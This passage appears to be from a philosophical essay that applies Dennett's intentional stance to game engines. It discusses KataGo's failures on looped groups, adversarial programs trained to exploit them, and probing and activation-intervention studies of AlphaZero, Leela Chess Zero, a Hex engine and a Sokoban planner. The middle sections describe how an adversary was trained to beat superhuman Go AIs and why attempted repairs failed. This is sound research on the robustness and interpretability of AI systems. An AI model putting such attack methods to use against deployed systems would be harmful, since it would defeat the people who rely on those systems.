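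The same choice arises with chess engines. If each position has 30 legal moves, looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of lines by 30. AlphaZero postpones this explosion by ignoring most lines. Tablebases postpone it too, since going from six pieces to seven multiplied the storage by about 120, which was still manageable. If postponing the explosion is enough to pass the test, both pass, and if it isn't, AlphaZero's search may fail. Either way, the new test already depends on how a system produces its responses, which was Block's point.

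Another reply is that the table's makers did the thinking. A programmer thought of any clever pun that Block's machine makes. Block contrasted this with a machine that can learn and solve problems itself. That machine's intelligence would be its own even though people had built it, just as a child's intelligence is not its parents'. By this standard, KataGo's moves are its own, because nobody chose them in advance.

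But nobody chose a tablebase's moves either. Its makers wrote a short program that worked backwards from checkmate, and many of the wins it found were unknown to any player. One could say that this program did the thinking and the table only stores the results. Block's case, though, rests on how little processing the machine does when it responds, not on where its answers came from. He wrote in a note that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no intelligent makers.

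A defender of Dennett could instead accept that the table has beliefs, though only about endings with seven pieces or fewer. This position is coherent, but it fits poorly with our normal assumption that a single belief can lead to many different actions. A player who believes that the king is unsafe may defend it now, refuse to capture a pawn next move, and avoid exchanging a defender later. In an uncompressed table, each entry is separate, so changing one would affect only the choices that depend on it. "It believes the king is unsafe" would still describe a pattern in the moves, but no single state in the table would be responsible for them.

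The remaining option is to add a condition on the inner process. The condition need not require a believer to work like a human. Block imagined Martians who behave just as we do but whose minds work quite differently, and he thought calling them unintelligent would be chauvinism. His argument excludes one type of process without saying what all intelligent processes have in common, and he admitted that he could not say much about the "richness" that the machine lacks.

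For game engines, the condition might be that the system did not have its answer to each position stored beforehand. This excludes the tablebase but not Jones, who has nothing stored and only passes on other people's moves, so the condition needs a second clause that excludes copying. That addition illustrates Block's own warning that such conditions tend to multiply. He also described a computer that imitates a person by calculating the movements of every particle in the person's body. It stores no answers, but he thought it was arguably not intelligent either.

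That example is less convincing than the table, and Block conceded that he had not fully argued for it. A computer that simulated every transistor in the machine running KataGo would go through the same evaluations and the same search, only more slowly. If KataGo believes that a group is alive, it is hard to see why the simulation would not. An acceptable condition should therefore exclude stored answers but not simulation. Applying it to a trained network would require examining what the network computes.

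### What a graded test can and cannot settle

The thermostat is a problem only if the test must give a yes or no answer. On a graded reading, the test measures how much ascribing beliefs improves on the best description without goals that works in the same time, and over how wide a range of situations. Nobody has to decide how many bits of improvement make a believer. The lectern and the alphabetical program score zero, and a thermostat scores close to zero. Jones scores well until one of the grandmasters is gone. A strong engine scores highly, but only within one game.

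Under a graded reading, a complete lookup table can still score as high as a system that works out its moves, or higher. More observations would not help distinguish them, since the two could behave identically in every position the table covers. Anyone who thinks the two differ in what they believe has to give up the claim that predictive success is all there is to belief.

Many chess engines search until an exchange leaves seven pieces on the board, then look up their moves in a tablebase. An opponent can predict the engine's play by saying "it believes this ending is won", and the prediction is at least as reliable after the exchange as before. On Dennett's 1981 view, the engine has the belief throughout, whereas on Block's view it may lose any such belief it had when it switches to the tablebase, even though its play is then perfect.

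## Ascribing false beliefs when the engine blunders

Unlike an engine that plays from a tablebase, a neural network makes mistakes. These are the hardest test of the intentional stance, which assumes that the system will do the reasonable thing. Suppose KataGo loses a huge group that a beginner would have saved. An observer could say that it falsely believed the group was safe, that it wanted something other than to win, or that the mistake was noise. The observer could also give up the intentional stance for this position and explain the mistake by the engine's design.

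A program can lose a game without making a mistake of this kind. 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that Shin Jin-seo won the deciding game of the July 2026 match by 11.5 points. Shin had a two-stone head start, so KataGo could have lost without misjudging any particular group.

### Predicting people's mistakes

Dennett held that a system has the beliefs it ought to have, given its senses, needs and history, and that it does what would be rational given those beliefs. The philosopher Stephen Stich thought this standard was too high for people, and criticised Dennett's "infatuation with idealized rationality" in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011, first published in 1981). People reason badly, and their friends can often predict how. A gambler who has just seen five blacks at roulette may bet on red because red seems due. Nobody ought to believe that,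 yet ascribing the belief predicts the bet. Stich proposed a "derationalized" version of the intentional stance, in which we expect people to think as we do, failings included.

Dennett replied in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981) with the example of a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter and gives 11 cents change. When the customer points out the mistake, we expect the boy to be surprised and hand over two more cents, because we think he believed the change was right and wants to be honest. We are still relying on his rationality. But no belief explains the slip itself. He need not believe that 25 minus 12 is 11, and there may be no fact about which false belief he had. To explain why he slipped, we need the design stance or the physical stance.

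Stich's alternative works less well for engines than for people. An observer who expected KataGo to think like a strong human would predict that it would save the group. An observer using Dennett's version would make the same wrong prediction, but would at least know what to look for afterwards, such as a sign of surprise.

Stich also recounts Dennett's thought experiment about two robots that behave like a woman called Mary. One robot's internal processes copy Mary's. The other reaches the same results by different computations, so its delays and errors may not match hers. Dennett thought that we could predict both robots' actions equally well from Mary's beliefs. That is true only if the errors are unimportant, but someone trying to beat an engine needs to predict its errors most of all.

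### How a weak player beats KataGo

A group's liberties are the empty points next to it. A group is dead when its owner can no longer save it, even if its stones are still on the board. A group's stones usually form a line or a branching shape, but occasionally they form a loop around enemy stones. KataGo may then treat the group as safe when the opponent is about to capture it.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* found this weakness by training a second program, the adversary, against frozen copies of KataGo. Training began against an early version and moved on to stronger versions with more search. The adversary learned only from its own turns. Its search used KataGo's network to choose KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that KataGo would find the best move, so it simulated part of KataGo and did not use the intentional stance.

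A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Playing without search, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent after its last move and expected to win by about 135 points. It was one move from losing by about 86. A false belief about the score explains this blunder well, because a player so far ahead could reasonably pass. The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and this adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

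They trained another adversary against the corrected KataGo, and it won by capturing looped groups. The table shows its results by the amount of search KataGo used, measured in visits, which are playouts including any carried over from the previous move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
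| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows are for KataGo without the passing rule, but the rule made little difference at 4,096 visits. With that much search, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. The adversary plays at the level of a novice, and a novice on the research team beat it.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, analysed one of the adversary's wins. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo put its own chance of winning above 90 per cent before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began building a small square group, which KataGo surrounded and which looked dead by normal standards. KataGo's surrounding stones joined up in a loop, and from move 74 the adversary gradually encircled them. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved them with moves that someone with only a few months' experience might find. It played elsewhere and lost the loop.

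Pelrine learned the strategy from the game records and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based program on a public server. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

### A liberty count that goes round in circles

KataGo's author, David Wu, proposed an explanation in a 2023 comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. In the convolutional networks that KataGo then used, information travels across the board mostly from one point to the next, layer by layer. Wu suggested that the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals along its stones. A simplified version of the message that stone $s$ passes to its neighbour $t$ is

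$$m_{s\to t} = \ell(s) + \sum_{u \neq t} m_{u\to s}$$

where $\ell(s)$ is the number of liberties beside $s$, and the sum adds the messages that $s$ has received from its other neighbours in the group. A stone's estimate for the whole group is its own liberties plus all the messages it has received.

Suppose that 20 stones form a line and each has one liberty of its own. After 20 steps, every stone's estimate is 20, the correct total. If the same stones form a loop, each has received a message of 20 from both directions after 20 steps, so its estimate is 1 + 20 + 20 = 41. Every further step adds two more, because the messages keep going round the loop and the same liberties are counted again.

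A correct method would be harder to learn because it would have to track which points it had already counted. Wu estimated that large loops of the dangerous kind occur in fewer than one game in 1,000, so training would do little to teach the network this method. He was more than 70 per cent confident that this account was broadly right.

Wu later gave another example of a rule that fails on loops, in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (2026). Players often judge whether an eye is real by the four points diagonally next to it. If the opponent controls two or more of them, the eye is usually false, meaning it will not keep the group alive. But a looped group can live with two eyes that look false by this rule. A network that relied on the rule would underestimate the strength of some looped groups. The adversary exploits the opposite error, so the eye rule alone cannot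 explain its wins.

### Attempts at repair

Wu selected positions with looped groups by hand, and from December 2022 about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games started from them. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 400 games against a new KataGo network with search. But after the researchers trained it further against this network, the adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing looped groups.

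Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. The first was Wu's method of adding positions, which he had kept using. The second was to alternate between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third was to replace the convolutional network with a transformer. New adversaries beat all three of the resulting programs, as the table shows. The figure for December 2023 comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

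| Repaired version of KataGo | Won by a new adversary at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | 27% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | 42% |
| Transformer | 78% |

The figures can't be used to rank the repairs, because each version faced a different adversary. With enough search, the version trained over nine rounds reliably beat the adversaries it had trained against, but not new ones. The new attacks varied the size and position of the loop and the shape of the stones inside it. Humans hardly notice these differences and find the variants about equally easy to defend against.

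In March 2026, Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considered the underlying problem unsolved, because a looped group can occur with too many combinations of liberties, eyes and neighbouring groups for training to cover them all. KataGo's move to transformers in summer 2026 may not solve it either. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained still had the problem, though they did not rule out that a much deeper one would solve it.

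### Three descriptions of the same blunder

An observer might describe the blunder in three ways, which lead to different predictions. One is that KataGo falsely believes that the group is safe. Another is that KataGo has no concept of the group as a unit, and so lacks the concept it would need to have a belief about the group. The third, which takes the design stance, is that KataGo's liberty count fails on loops.

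| Description | New positions | More search | Value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| It believes the group is safe | It neglects the group, with or without a loop | It defends once it finds the capture | High until it finds the capture |
| It has no concept of the group as a unit | It misjudges large groups of any shape | It defends once it finds the capture | Falls gradually as parts of the group come under threat |
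| Its liberty count fails on loops | It misjudges loops, but not the same group with the loop broken | It defends only if the search reaches the capture | High until the search reaches the capture |

The liberty-count description did best on new positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* took a position from a real game in which KataGo's looped group was already doomed, and changed the colour of one stone to break the loop. The group was still doomed, and its liberty count and the best move were unchanged. Yet many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently. Wu likewise found that KataGo had no trouble with surrounded groups if the surrounding stones did not join up.

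This counts against the second description, since KataGo can judge a large group correctly when the group does not form a loop. The first description fits only if we add that KataGo believes looped groups in particular are safe, and we have no reason to expect a reasonable player to believe that.

Under all three descriptions, more search should help, and it did. Pelrine chose ten positions in which KataGo had its last chance to win and missed it with 1,600 visits. KataGo found a correct move in two of them with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. In those eight positions, "KataGo believes the group is safe" fits the engine at 1,600 visits but not at 500,000.

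More search should help less when the capture is further away, and the researchers found this too. In a sample of games that KataGo lost with 10 million visits per move, its last chance came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games with much less search. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, it chose a losing move in all five.

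A commenter on *Beyond the Board* suggested that some of the later attacks work mainly by delaying the loss until it is too many moves away for the engine's search to reach. Delay helps the attacker, but it does not explain why changing one stone altered the evaluation so much, because the researchers made that comparison with the network alone, which does not look ahead.

KataGo's value estimate also behaved as the first and third descriptions predict. It usually stayed above 99 per cent for most of a lost game and then collapsed, often only one move before the capture. This is the nearest thing in an engine to the lemonade seller's surprise, and it supports ascribing a false belief to KataGo. But the boy will probably count more carefully next time, whereas KataGo's network stays the same until someone retrains it, so Pelrine could keep winning with the same strategy.

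The failed repairs give some support to a narrower version of the second description, that KataGo has no general concept of a looped group. A person with the concept can apply it to loops of any size, but KataGo learned to handle some variants and still failed on others. Tseng and colleagues conclude that such engines "fail to represent" looped shapes. This is too strong if it means the network does not respond to loops, because breaking the loop changes the network's evaluation. However, if the network were miscounting the liberties of looped groups, it would respond to every loop without representing any of them as a loop.

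The transformer's failure, however, weakens part of Wu's explanation. A transformer can combine information from distant points in a single layer, so it need not pass totals from stone to stone. It could still have learned a way of counting that fails on loops, but then the way convolutional networks pass information is not the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likelier cause, since in self-play an engine plays only opponents with the same blind spots.

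The first and third descriptions can both be true. The faulty count would explain why KataGo misjudges this group and not others. Ascribing the false belief lets us predict that KataGo will ignore threats to the group, play elsewhere and go on expecting to win. An opponent who knows only about the faulty count still has to work out what a player who thought the group was safe would do next.

### Different goals, noise and lucky defences

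Ascribing a different goal to KataGo, such as wanting to lose whenever it has a looped group, explains its play badly. KataGo plays the rest of the board to win, and with more search it often saves the group, so an observer who ascribed that goal would have to add an excuse for each of these facts. Dennett called this kind of defence a "Pickwickian explosion" and thought it was one way an interpretation can turn out to be simply wrong.

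Whether the blunder counts as noise depends on which games the observer wants to describe. Suppose a clause about looped groups takes 300 bits to state and saves 10 bits in describing each game that such a group decides. The clause offsets its own length after 30 of those games. Wu estimates that such groups decide fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games. Someone who watches only ordinary games would therefore have to see more than 30,000 to offset the clause's length, and can reasonably leave it out. Someone who watches KataGo play the adversary needs the clause after about 30 games.

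Some blunders don't make sense even given a false belief. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits without using a loop. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier position prevented KataGo from recapturing. A false belief that it could recapture doesn't explain the sacrifice, which would have gained nothing even if the recapture had been legal. That belief is also hard to ascribe, because the network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids. No obvious belief makes the move reasonable, so the observer has to treat it as noise or look for a cause in the design.

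A good move can also mislead an observer. Pelrine examined ten games that the adversary lost and found that KataGo had broken out of the encirclement in six of them. Most of the moves are weak evidence that it had seen the danger, because a player with a big lead would also make them to finish the game safely. An early KataGo network survived some attacks because it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do. Before ascribing the belief that a group is in danger, an observer should check that KataGo leaves the group alone when it is safe.

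### Brown, Jones and the missing fact

Brown and Jones, who bet on the dots in Dennett's noisy frames, also appear in his paper as rival interpreters of a woman, Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires but sometimes make different predictions, even on a matter of life and death, and each treats his own failed predictions as noise. Dennett held that if both are right equally often, and neither can find a pattern in the failures that would improve his account, no deeper fact decides which of them has described Ella's real beliefs.

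Suppose Brown and Jones disagree about the KataGo of 2026. Brown says it understands looped groups but occasionally makes mistakes. Jones says it has learned many separate cases and has no general understanding. Brown will usually win when they bet on positions like those added in training, and Jones will win more often when a newly trained adversary chooses the position. Both can use this pattern to improve their accounts, so their dispute does not meet Dennett's condition.

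New positions can also help distinguish between more specific beliefs. Brown might say KataGo believes that its looped group has plenty of liberties, while Jones might say it believes that the group has two eyes. To test this, an observer could surround the group with permanently alive enemy groups, leaving it many liberties but no eyes. If KataGo believes only that the group has plenty of liberties, it should expect the group to die eventually, but if it believes the group has two eyes, it should still consider the group safe.

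Dennett describes a harder case in a footnote, where two people, Brown and Jones, agree on everything a machine will do but disagree about which of its outputs are errors. Wu noted two simple ways to define how many liberties a group has. The first counts the different empty points next to the group, and the second is a sum taken from stone to stone, which gives nearly the same answer except on loops. Brown could say that KataGo is trying to compute the first and makes mistakes on loops, while Jones could say that it computes the second without error. No further position would show which of them is right, because they predict the same moves.

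Dennett thought that such questions have no answer, but for a Go engine, the rules give a reason to prefer Brown's description. A player captures a group by filling the actual points around it, and KataGo uses its estimate to judge whether that will happen. If the estimate makes the group look safe but it then dies, KataGo was wrong about the group, even if it made no mistake in the calculation. The belief was therefore false, but this does not settle whether it was about liberties, eyes or simply safety, if no position distinguishes them.

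Dennett accepted that someone who looked more closely at the mechanism might have predicted what Ella would do. But he regarded this as moving to the design or physical stance, and a successful prediction from there does not show that one interpreter had been right about her beliefs. Someone who thinks there must be a fact about which belief KataGo has will want to look for it inside the network.

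## What examining the network's activations adds

Fodor held that beliefs are real only where internal structures match them. On this view, "KataGo believes this group is alive" is true only if something inside the program represents the group as alive and helps cause the moves we explain by the belief.

In *A Cure for the Common Code* (1978), his review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, Dennett replied by recalling a programmer's complaint that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The complaint was useful because opponents could count on chasing that queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The habit emerged from processes that had other functions. Dennett saw no reason to expect a more direct relation between people's beliefs and what goes on in their brains.

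Dennett returned to this point in *Real Patterns* with a second set of frames. A sharp process had drawn the squares in frames A to F. For the new frames, the program scattered black dots around evenly spaced centres, so that black shaded gradually into white. It then repeatedly placed a small window at random on the frame and changed all the dots inside it to the majority colour. This produced edges, though no step had drawn one. A careful observer can still tell the two kinds of frame apart, because the sharp process nearly always puts an edge exactly at the tenth dot, while the blurred one often misses by a dot. Dennett thought it could be rational to ignore this difference and describe both as black squares.

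That is good advice for someone who only wants to predict most of the dots, but predicting the exceptions requires knowing which process produced them. The same may be true of a game engine.

### Training a probe

A network's activations are just numbers. To find out whether they carry a particular property of the position, such as how safe the king is, a researcher trains a probe. The researcher runs the network on many positions, records the activations $z$ at one layer, and labels each position with the true value $c$ of the property. The simplest probe is a weighted sum:

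$$\hat{c} = w^{\top} z + b$$

Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to make the average squared error small. When they probed AlphaZero, McGrath and colleagues added a penalty, $\lambda \sum_i |w_i|$, which pushes most of the weights to zero, so that the probe has to rely on a few activations. They then scored each probe on new positions by

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c-\hat{c})^2}{\sum (c-\bar{c})^2}$$

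where $\bar{c}$ is the average value of the property. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

A high score alone proves little, because a powerful enough probe could work out the answer itself. The position is the network's input, and everything about the king's safety follows from it. The network can only put some of that information into a form that a simple reader can use. The researcher therefore has to use controls to show that the property is easier to read from these activations than from something else. One control trains the same probe on the raw input, another uses a copy of the network with random parameters, and a third replaces the labels with random numbers. If the probe does about as well in the control, its success isn't evidence of what the network has learned.

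KataGo's ownership output works much like a probe, except that training adjusted the whole network, not just the output, to make ownership easy to read.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from a set of 100,000 human games. Many of their concepts were components of Stockfish 8's evaluation, such as king safety, threats and mobility. They wrote another 116 themselves, most of them simpler, such as whether a player still has both bishops. As controls, they also trained probes on the raw input and on random labels. They trained a separate probe for every concept at every layer and at many points during AlphaZero's million training steps, so they could see when in training and at which layer a concept became readable.

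The probes could reconstruct Stockfish's overall score surprisingly well, with an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers. They did badly until about 16,000 training steps and stopped improving at about 128,000. Many other concepts became readable from around 32,000 steps, when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing fast.

With each layer, it became steadily easier to read from the activations whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. This is close to what we ascribed to White in the position with the pawn on a7, except that there the threat would arise only after White took the pawn. Stockfish's measures of threats in general and of material imbalance were most readable in an early layer and then faded, so a researcher who probed only the last layer would have missed them. The network may use these quantities partway through its computation and then discard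 them, or it may store them in a form that a weighted sum can't read.

Some concepts never became readable, and many of these concerned pawns. That doesn't show that AlphaZero ignores these concepts, because a probe that has to rely on few activations may not be able to track so many pawns.

McGrath and colleagues also examined the test positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was most wrong. In all 12 of those that the probe scored too favourably for White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search looks further ahead when an exchange is in progress. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to evaluate such positions. The activations therefore probably reflected the coming loss of the queen, and the probe's apparent error came from treating Stockfish's score as the truth.

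The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimate from the human concepts:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh\left(\sum_j w_j c_j + b\right)$$

When the concepts were the differences in the number of each kind of piece, the regression's weights settled near the values that chess teachers give the pieces. With six broader concepts, material began to count at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility only from about 32,000. This order fits what the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik noticed in AlphaZero's games. The regression finds a short description of one of the network's outputs, as an observer does of its moves, without using the activations. It can support the claim that AlphaZero came to value king safety later than material.

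McGrath and colleagues cautioned that their probes show correlation, not causation. A probe for king safety may be detecting some other property that usually accompanies it. Even if the probe does detect king safety, the network may not use the activations it reads to choose a move. One could test this by changing the position or the activations, but the researchers pointed out a difficulty with each. Changing the position rarely changes only one concept. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem, but it may put the network into a state that never occurs in play, and its output would then mean little.

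### Knowing a concept and using it in Hex

An observer can also compare a probe's output with what the engine does. In the board game Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and the winner is the first to connect their own two sides of the board. There are no captures or draws. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an AlphaZero-type engine for a 9 by 9 board at 21 stages of its training.

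They chose nine concepts that players teach to beginners. One is the bridge, a pair of stones with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of the cells, the owner fills the other and the stones connect. The same logic keeps a Go group with four empty points in a row alive. For each concept, they generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some without, and trained probes to tell the two kinds apart. As a control, they moved the cells to new places, using the same random rearrangement for every board. The scrambled boards contained the same information, but the patterns no longer meant anything in Hex. They reported the probe's accuracy on real boards minus its accuracy on scrambled ones.

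Lovering and colleagues built 100 boards per concept for the behavioural tests. On most of these, the opponent attacks the pattern and the engine must reply correctly to win. By the end of training, the engine could use all the helpful patterns to win. Its behaviour started to improve before the probe results did, and the search found the right replies before the policy did. They concluded that the search discovers a concept first and the network later learns it by copying the search's choices.

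For a time, the engine played as if it believed that a bridge connects its stones, although its network hardly distinguished bridges from other arrangements. Someone relying on probes alone would have dated the belief too late. The probes were accurate about the network, but they didn't examine the search, on which the engine's skill depended at that stage.

The results for dead cells were less clear. A cell is dead if filling it cannot affect who wins, whichever player fills it. A good player never needs to play there, but at the end of training the engine still made pointless moves in about a quarter of the tests. Lovering and colleagues remark that the engine may either fail to recognize dead cells or be indifferent to them. Its training rewarded only winning, and a wasted move makes no difference when the game is already won or lost, so an engine that knew a cell was dead could still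 fill it.

The probes read dead cells less accurately than other concepts, but this could be because the engine fails to notice them or because it has no reason to keep track of them. It would help to check, board by board, whether the engine fills cells that its own activations mark as dead, which the study did not do. A simpler test would be to give the engine a board with a dead cell where wasting the turn loses the game. An engine that was merely indifferent to dead cells would leave the cell alone, while one that didn't recognise them would sometimes fill it and lose. The engine passed the tests for the helpful patterns, where a wasted move also lost the game. This makes indifference the better guess, although nobody designed those boards to make a dead cell tempting.

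### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Researchers have to intervene on a network's activations to find out whether it uses the information a probe can read from them. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this with the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, run without search. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores at a particular square. They selected about 22,500 puzzles, each with a single winning line, that this network solves and a smaller version does not. In a typical puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate.

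If the network looks ahead, the square where the rook will land should matter to its choice of the knight move. Jenner and colleagues altered a copy of each puzzle, for instance by adding or removing one piece, so that the network's preference changed but the smaller network was hardly affected. They ran the network on both versions, then ran it on the original again with the activations at one square in one layer replaced by those from the altered copy. If this makes the network less likely to choose the winning move, the original activations at that square contained something the network was using.

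The rook's future square was unusually important. Substituting its activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Substituting the activations of the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent. This comparison excludes the altered square and the square where the first move lands, which matter for obvious reasons.

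They also found a route by which the information travels. In a transformer, components called attention heads pass information between squares, using a weight for every pair of squares. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the square of the player's second move to the square of the first. Setting that single weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could also predict the player's second move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters.

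Together these results are good evidence that the network plays the knight sacrifice partly because of the rook move that will follow. However, the researchers used only hard puzzles that had one clear solution and that the network got right. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83 per cent of these puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before the selection, and the effects were weaker in the remaining 17 per cent. The researchers also followed only one line of play in each puzzle.

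Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to later moves and found effects from the player's third and fourth moves, though the fourth was near the limit of what a probe could detect. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two roughly equal solutions. Disturbing the network's activations at the square of the follow-up move in one solution often made the network more likely to begin the other, as we would expect if it compares the two. But Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

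The interventions on the network's activations identified which future move mattered and where it had its effect, which behaviour alone had not shown. Behaviour had already provided evidence against a sceptic who might claim that the network sacrifices knights in positions of a familiar shape, without regard to what follows. In the altered puzzles, a small change that spoiled the combination also changed the network's preferred move, and anyone could have observed that without looking inside the network.

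### Winning moves that the network drops

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), a later study of the same network, found cases where the moves alone are more misleading. The researchers worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer, by cancelling the later layers' contributions and sending the activations on to the policy output. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first, but the final output ranked another move above it. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". About 87 per cent required a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network played a quiet move instead.

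Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on puzzles where the network played a quiet move instead of the winning sacrifice. The results were much the same as on solved puzzles, though the effects were somewhat weaker. A probe could read the player's second move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, against 90 per cent for solved puzzles. So the network had worked out the continuation and then played something else. Someone who saw only the quiet move would naturally say that the network had overlooked the win, or believed that the sacrifice would fail.

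Its value estimate supports the same conclusion. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network gave a better value to the position after the winning move than to the position after the move it chose. An observer can check this without examining the activations, because the value estimate is an output. But it shows only that the network recognises the win after the sacrifice has been played. An observer has to look at the activations to learn that the winning move was already the favourite before the final layers acted.

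The researchers suspected that the late layers bias the network toward safe play, which usually helps but leads to mistakes when the right move is a sacrifice. To test this, they used ordinary positions, not puzzles, to calculate a change to the activations that would make the opponent's threats influence the network less. When they applied this change in layer 13, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

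This supports their explanation but does not establish it for every puzzle. With the same change, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Those puzzles had no earlier solution to uncover, so the change must also have helped simply by making the network more likely to choose bold moves, which are often the answer in puzzles.

"It thinks it should play safe" is a modern counterpart of "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The researchers found a way to turn down this preference, but they did not find a part of the network that explicitly represents it. They calculated which adjustment to the activations would most reduce the preference, and almost any habit of a network would yield such an adjustment. They acknowledge that they cannot describe exactly how the network implements this one.

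The full engine, which adds search to the network, does better. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the kind of search that produces Leela's training games, it spent an average of 93 per cent of its visits on the winning move. It would therefore be wrong to say that Leela believes the sacrifice fails. The most accurate description of the network without search is that it finds the win but does not act on it, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that it is rational. An observer could keep the assumption by ascribing a second goal, safety. But the network's training rewarded no such goal and would have favoured the sacrifice in these positions, which is a reason to explain the behaviour from the design stance instead.

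### Plans in Sokoban

In chess, the opponent's replies make it hard to compare a plan with what happens later. The puzzle game Sokoban has no opponent. The player must push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays this game without any search program or built-in model of the rules. The network carries a memory from one move to the next and updates it three times before each move. The researchers trained probes to predict two things about every square: from which direction the player will next step onto it, and in which direction the player will next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network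 stores for that square. These probes did far better than ones trained on the raw picture of the level.

Together, the readings for a whole level usually trace connected routes from the boxes to the targets before the player has moved. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the readings then predicted its later moves more accurately, as if the network had used the time to improve its plan.

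To test whether the network follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built 25 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 25 with a short and a long route for a box. They rotated and reflected the levels to make 200 of each kind. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They then added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. They counted an attempt as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the intervention with the weights of untrained probes.

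| What the researchers redirected | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The untrained probes succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, so some of the effect comes from disturbing the short route in any way. The trained probes still did much better.

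In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) showed that researchers can read the plan of a network of the same design without a probe. The network stores its memory in channels, each of which holds one number per square. In many channels, a high number means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. When the researchers erased what 59 of these path channels had stored from earlier steps, the network solved 57.6 per cent fewer levels. Erasing the 37 other channels reduced the number of levels solved by 10.5 per cent, and erasing 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

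Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to make the network take a different action by changing the channels. Changing the channels for the player's movement worked 53.2 per cent of the time, while the same intervention with probes had worked 20.7 per cent of the time. For box movements the gap was smaller, 86.3 against 82.5 per cent. They think the interventions with probes worked less often because the probes had given weight to channels that accompany the plan without causing anything, a danger that McGrath and colleagues had warned of.

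The network plans by starting path segments at both the boxes and the targets and extending them square by square until they meet. When a segment runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it, erasing it and leaving room for another route. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

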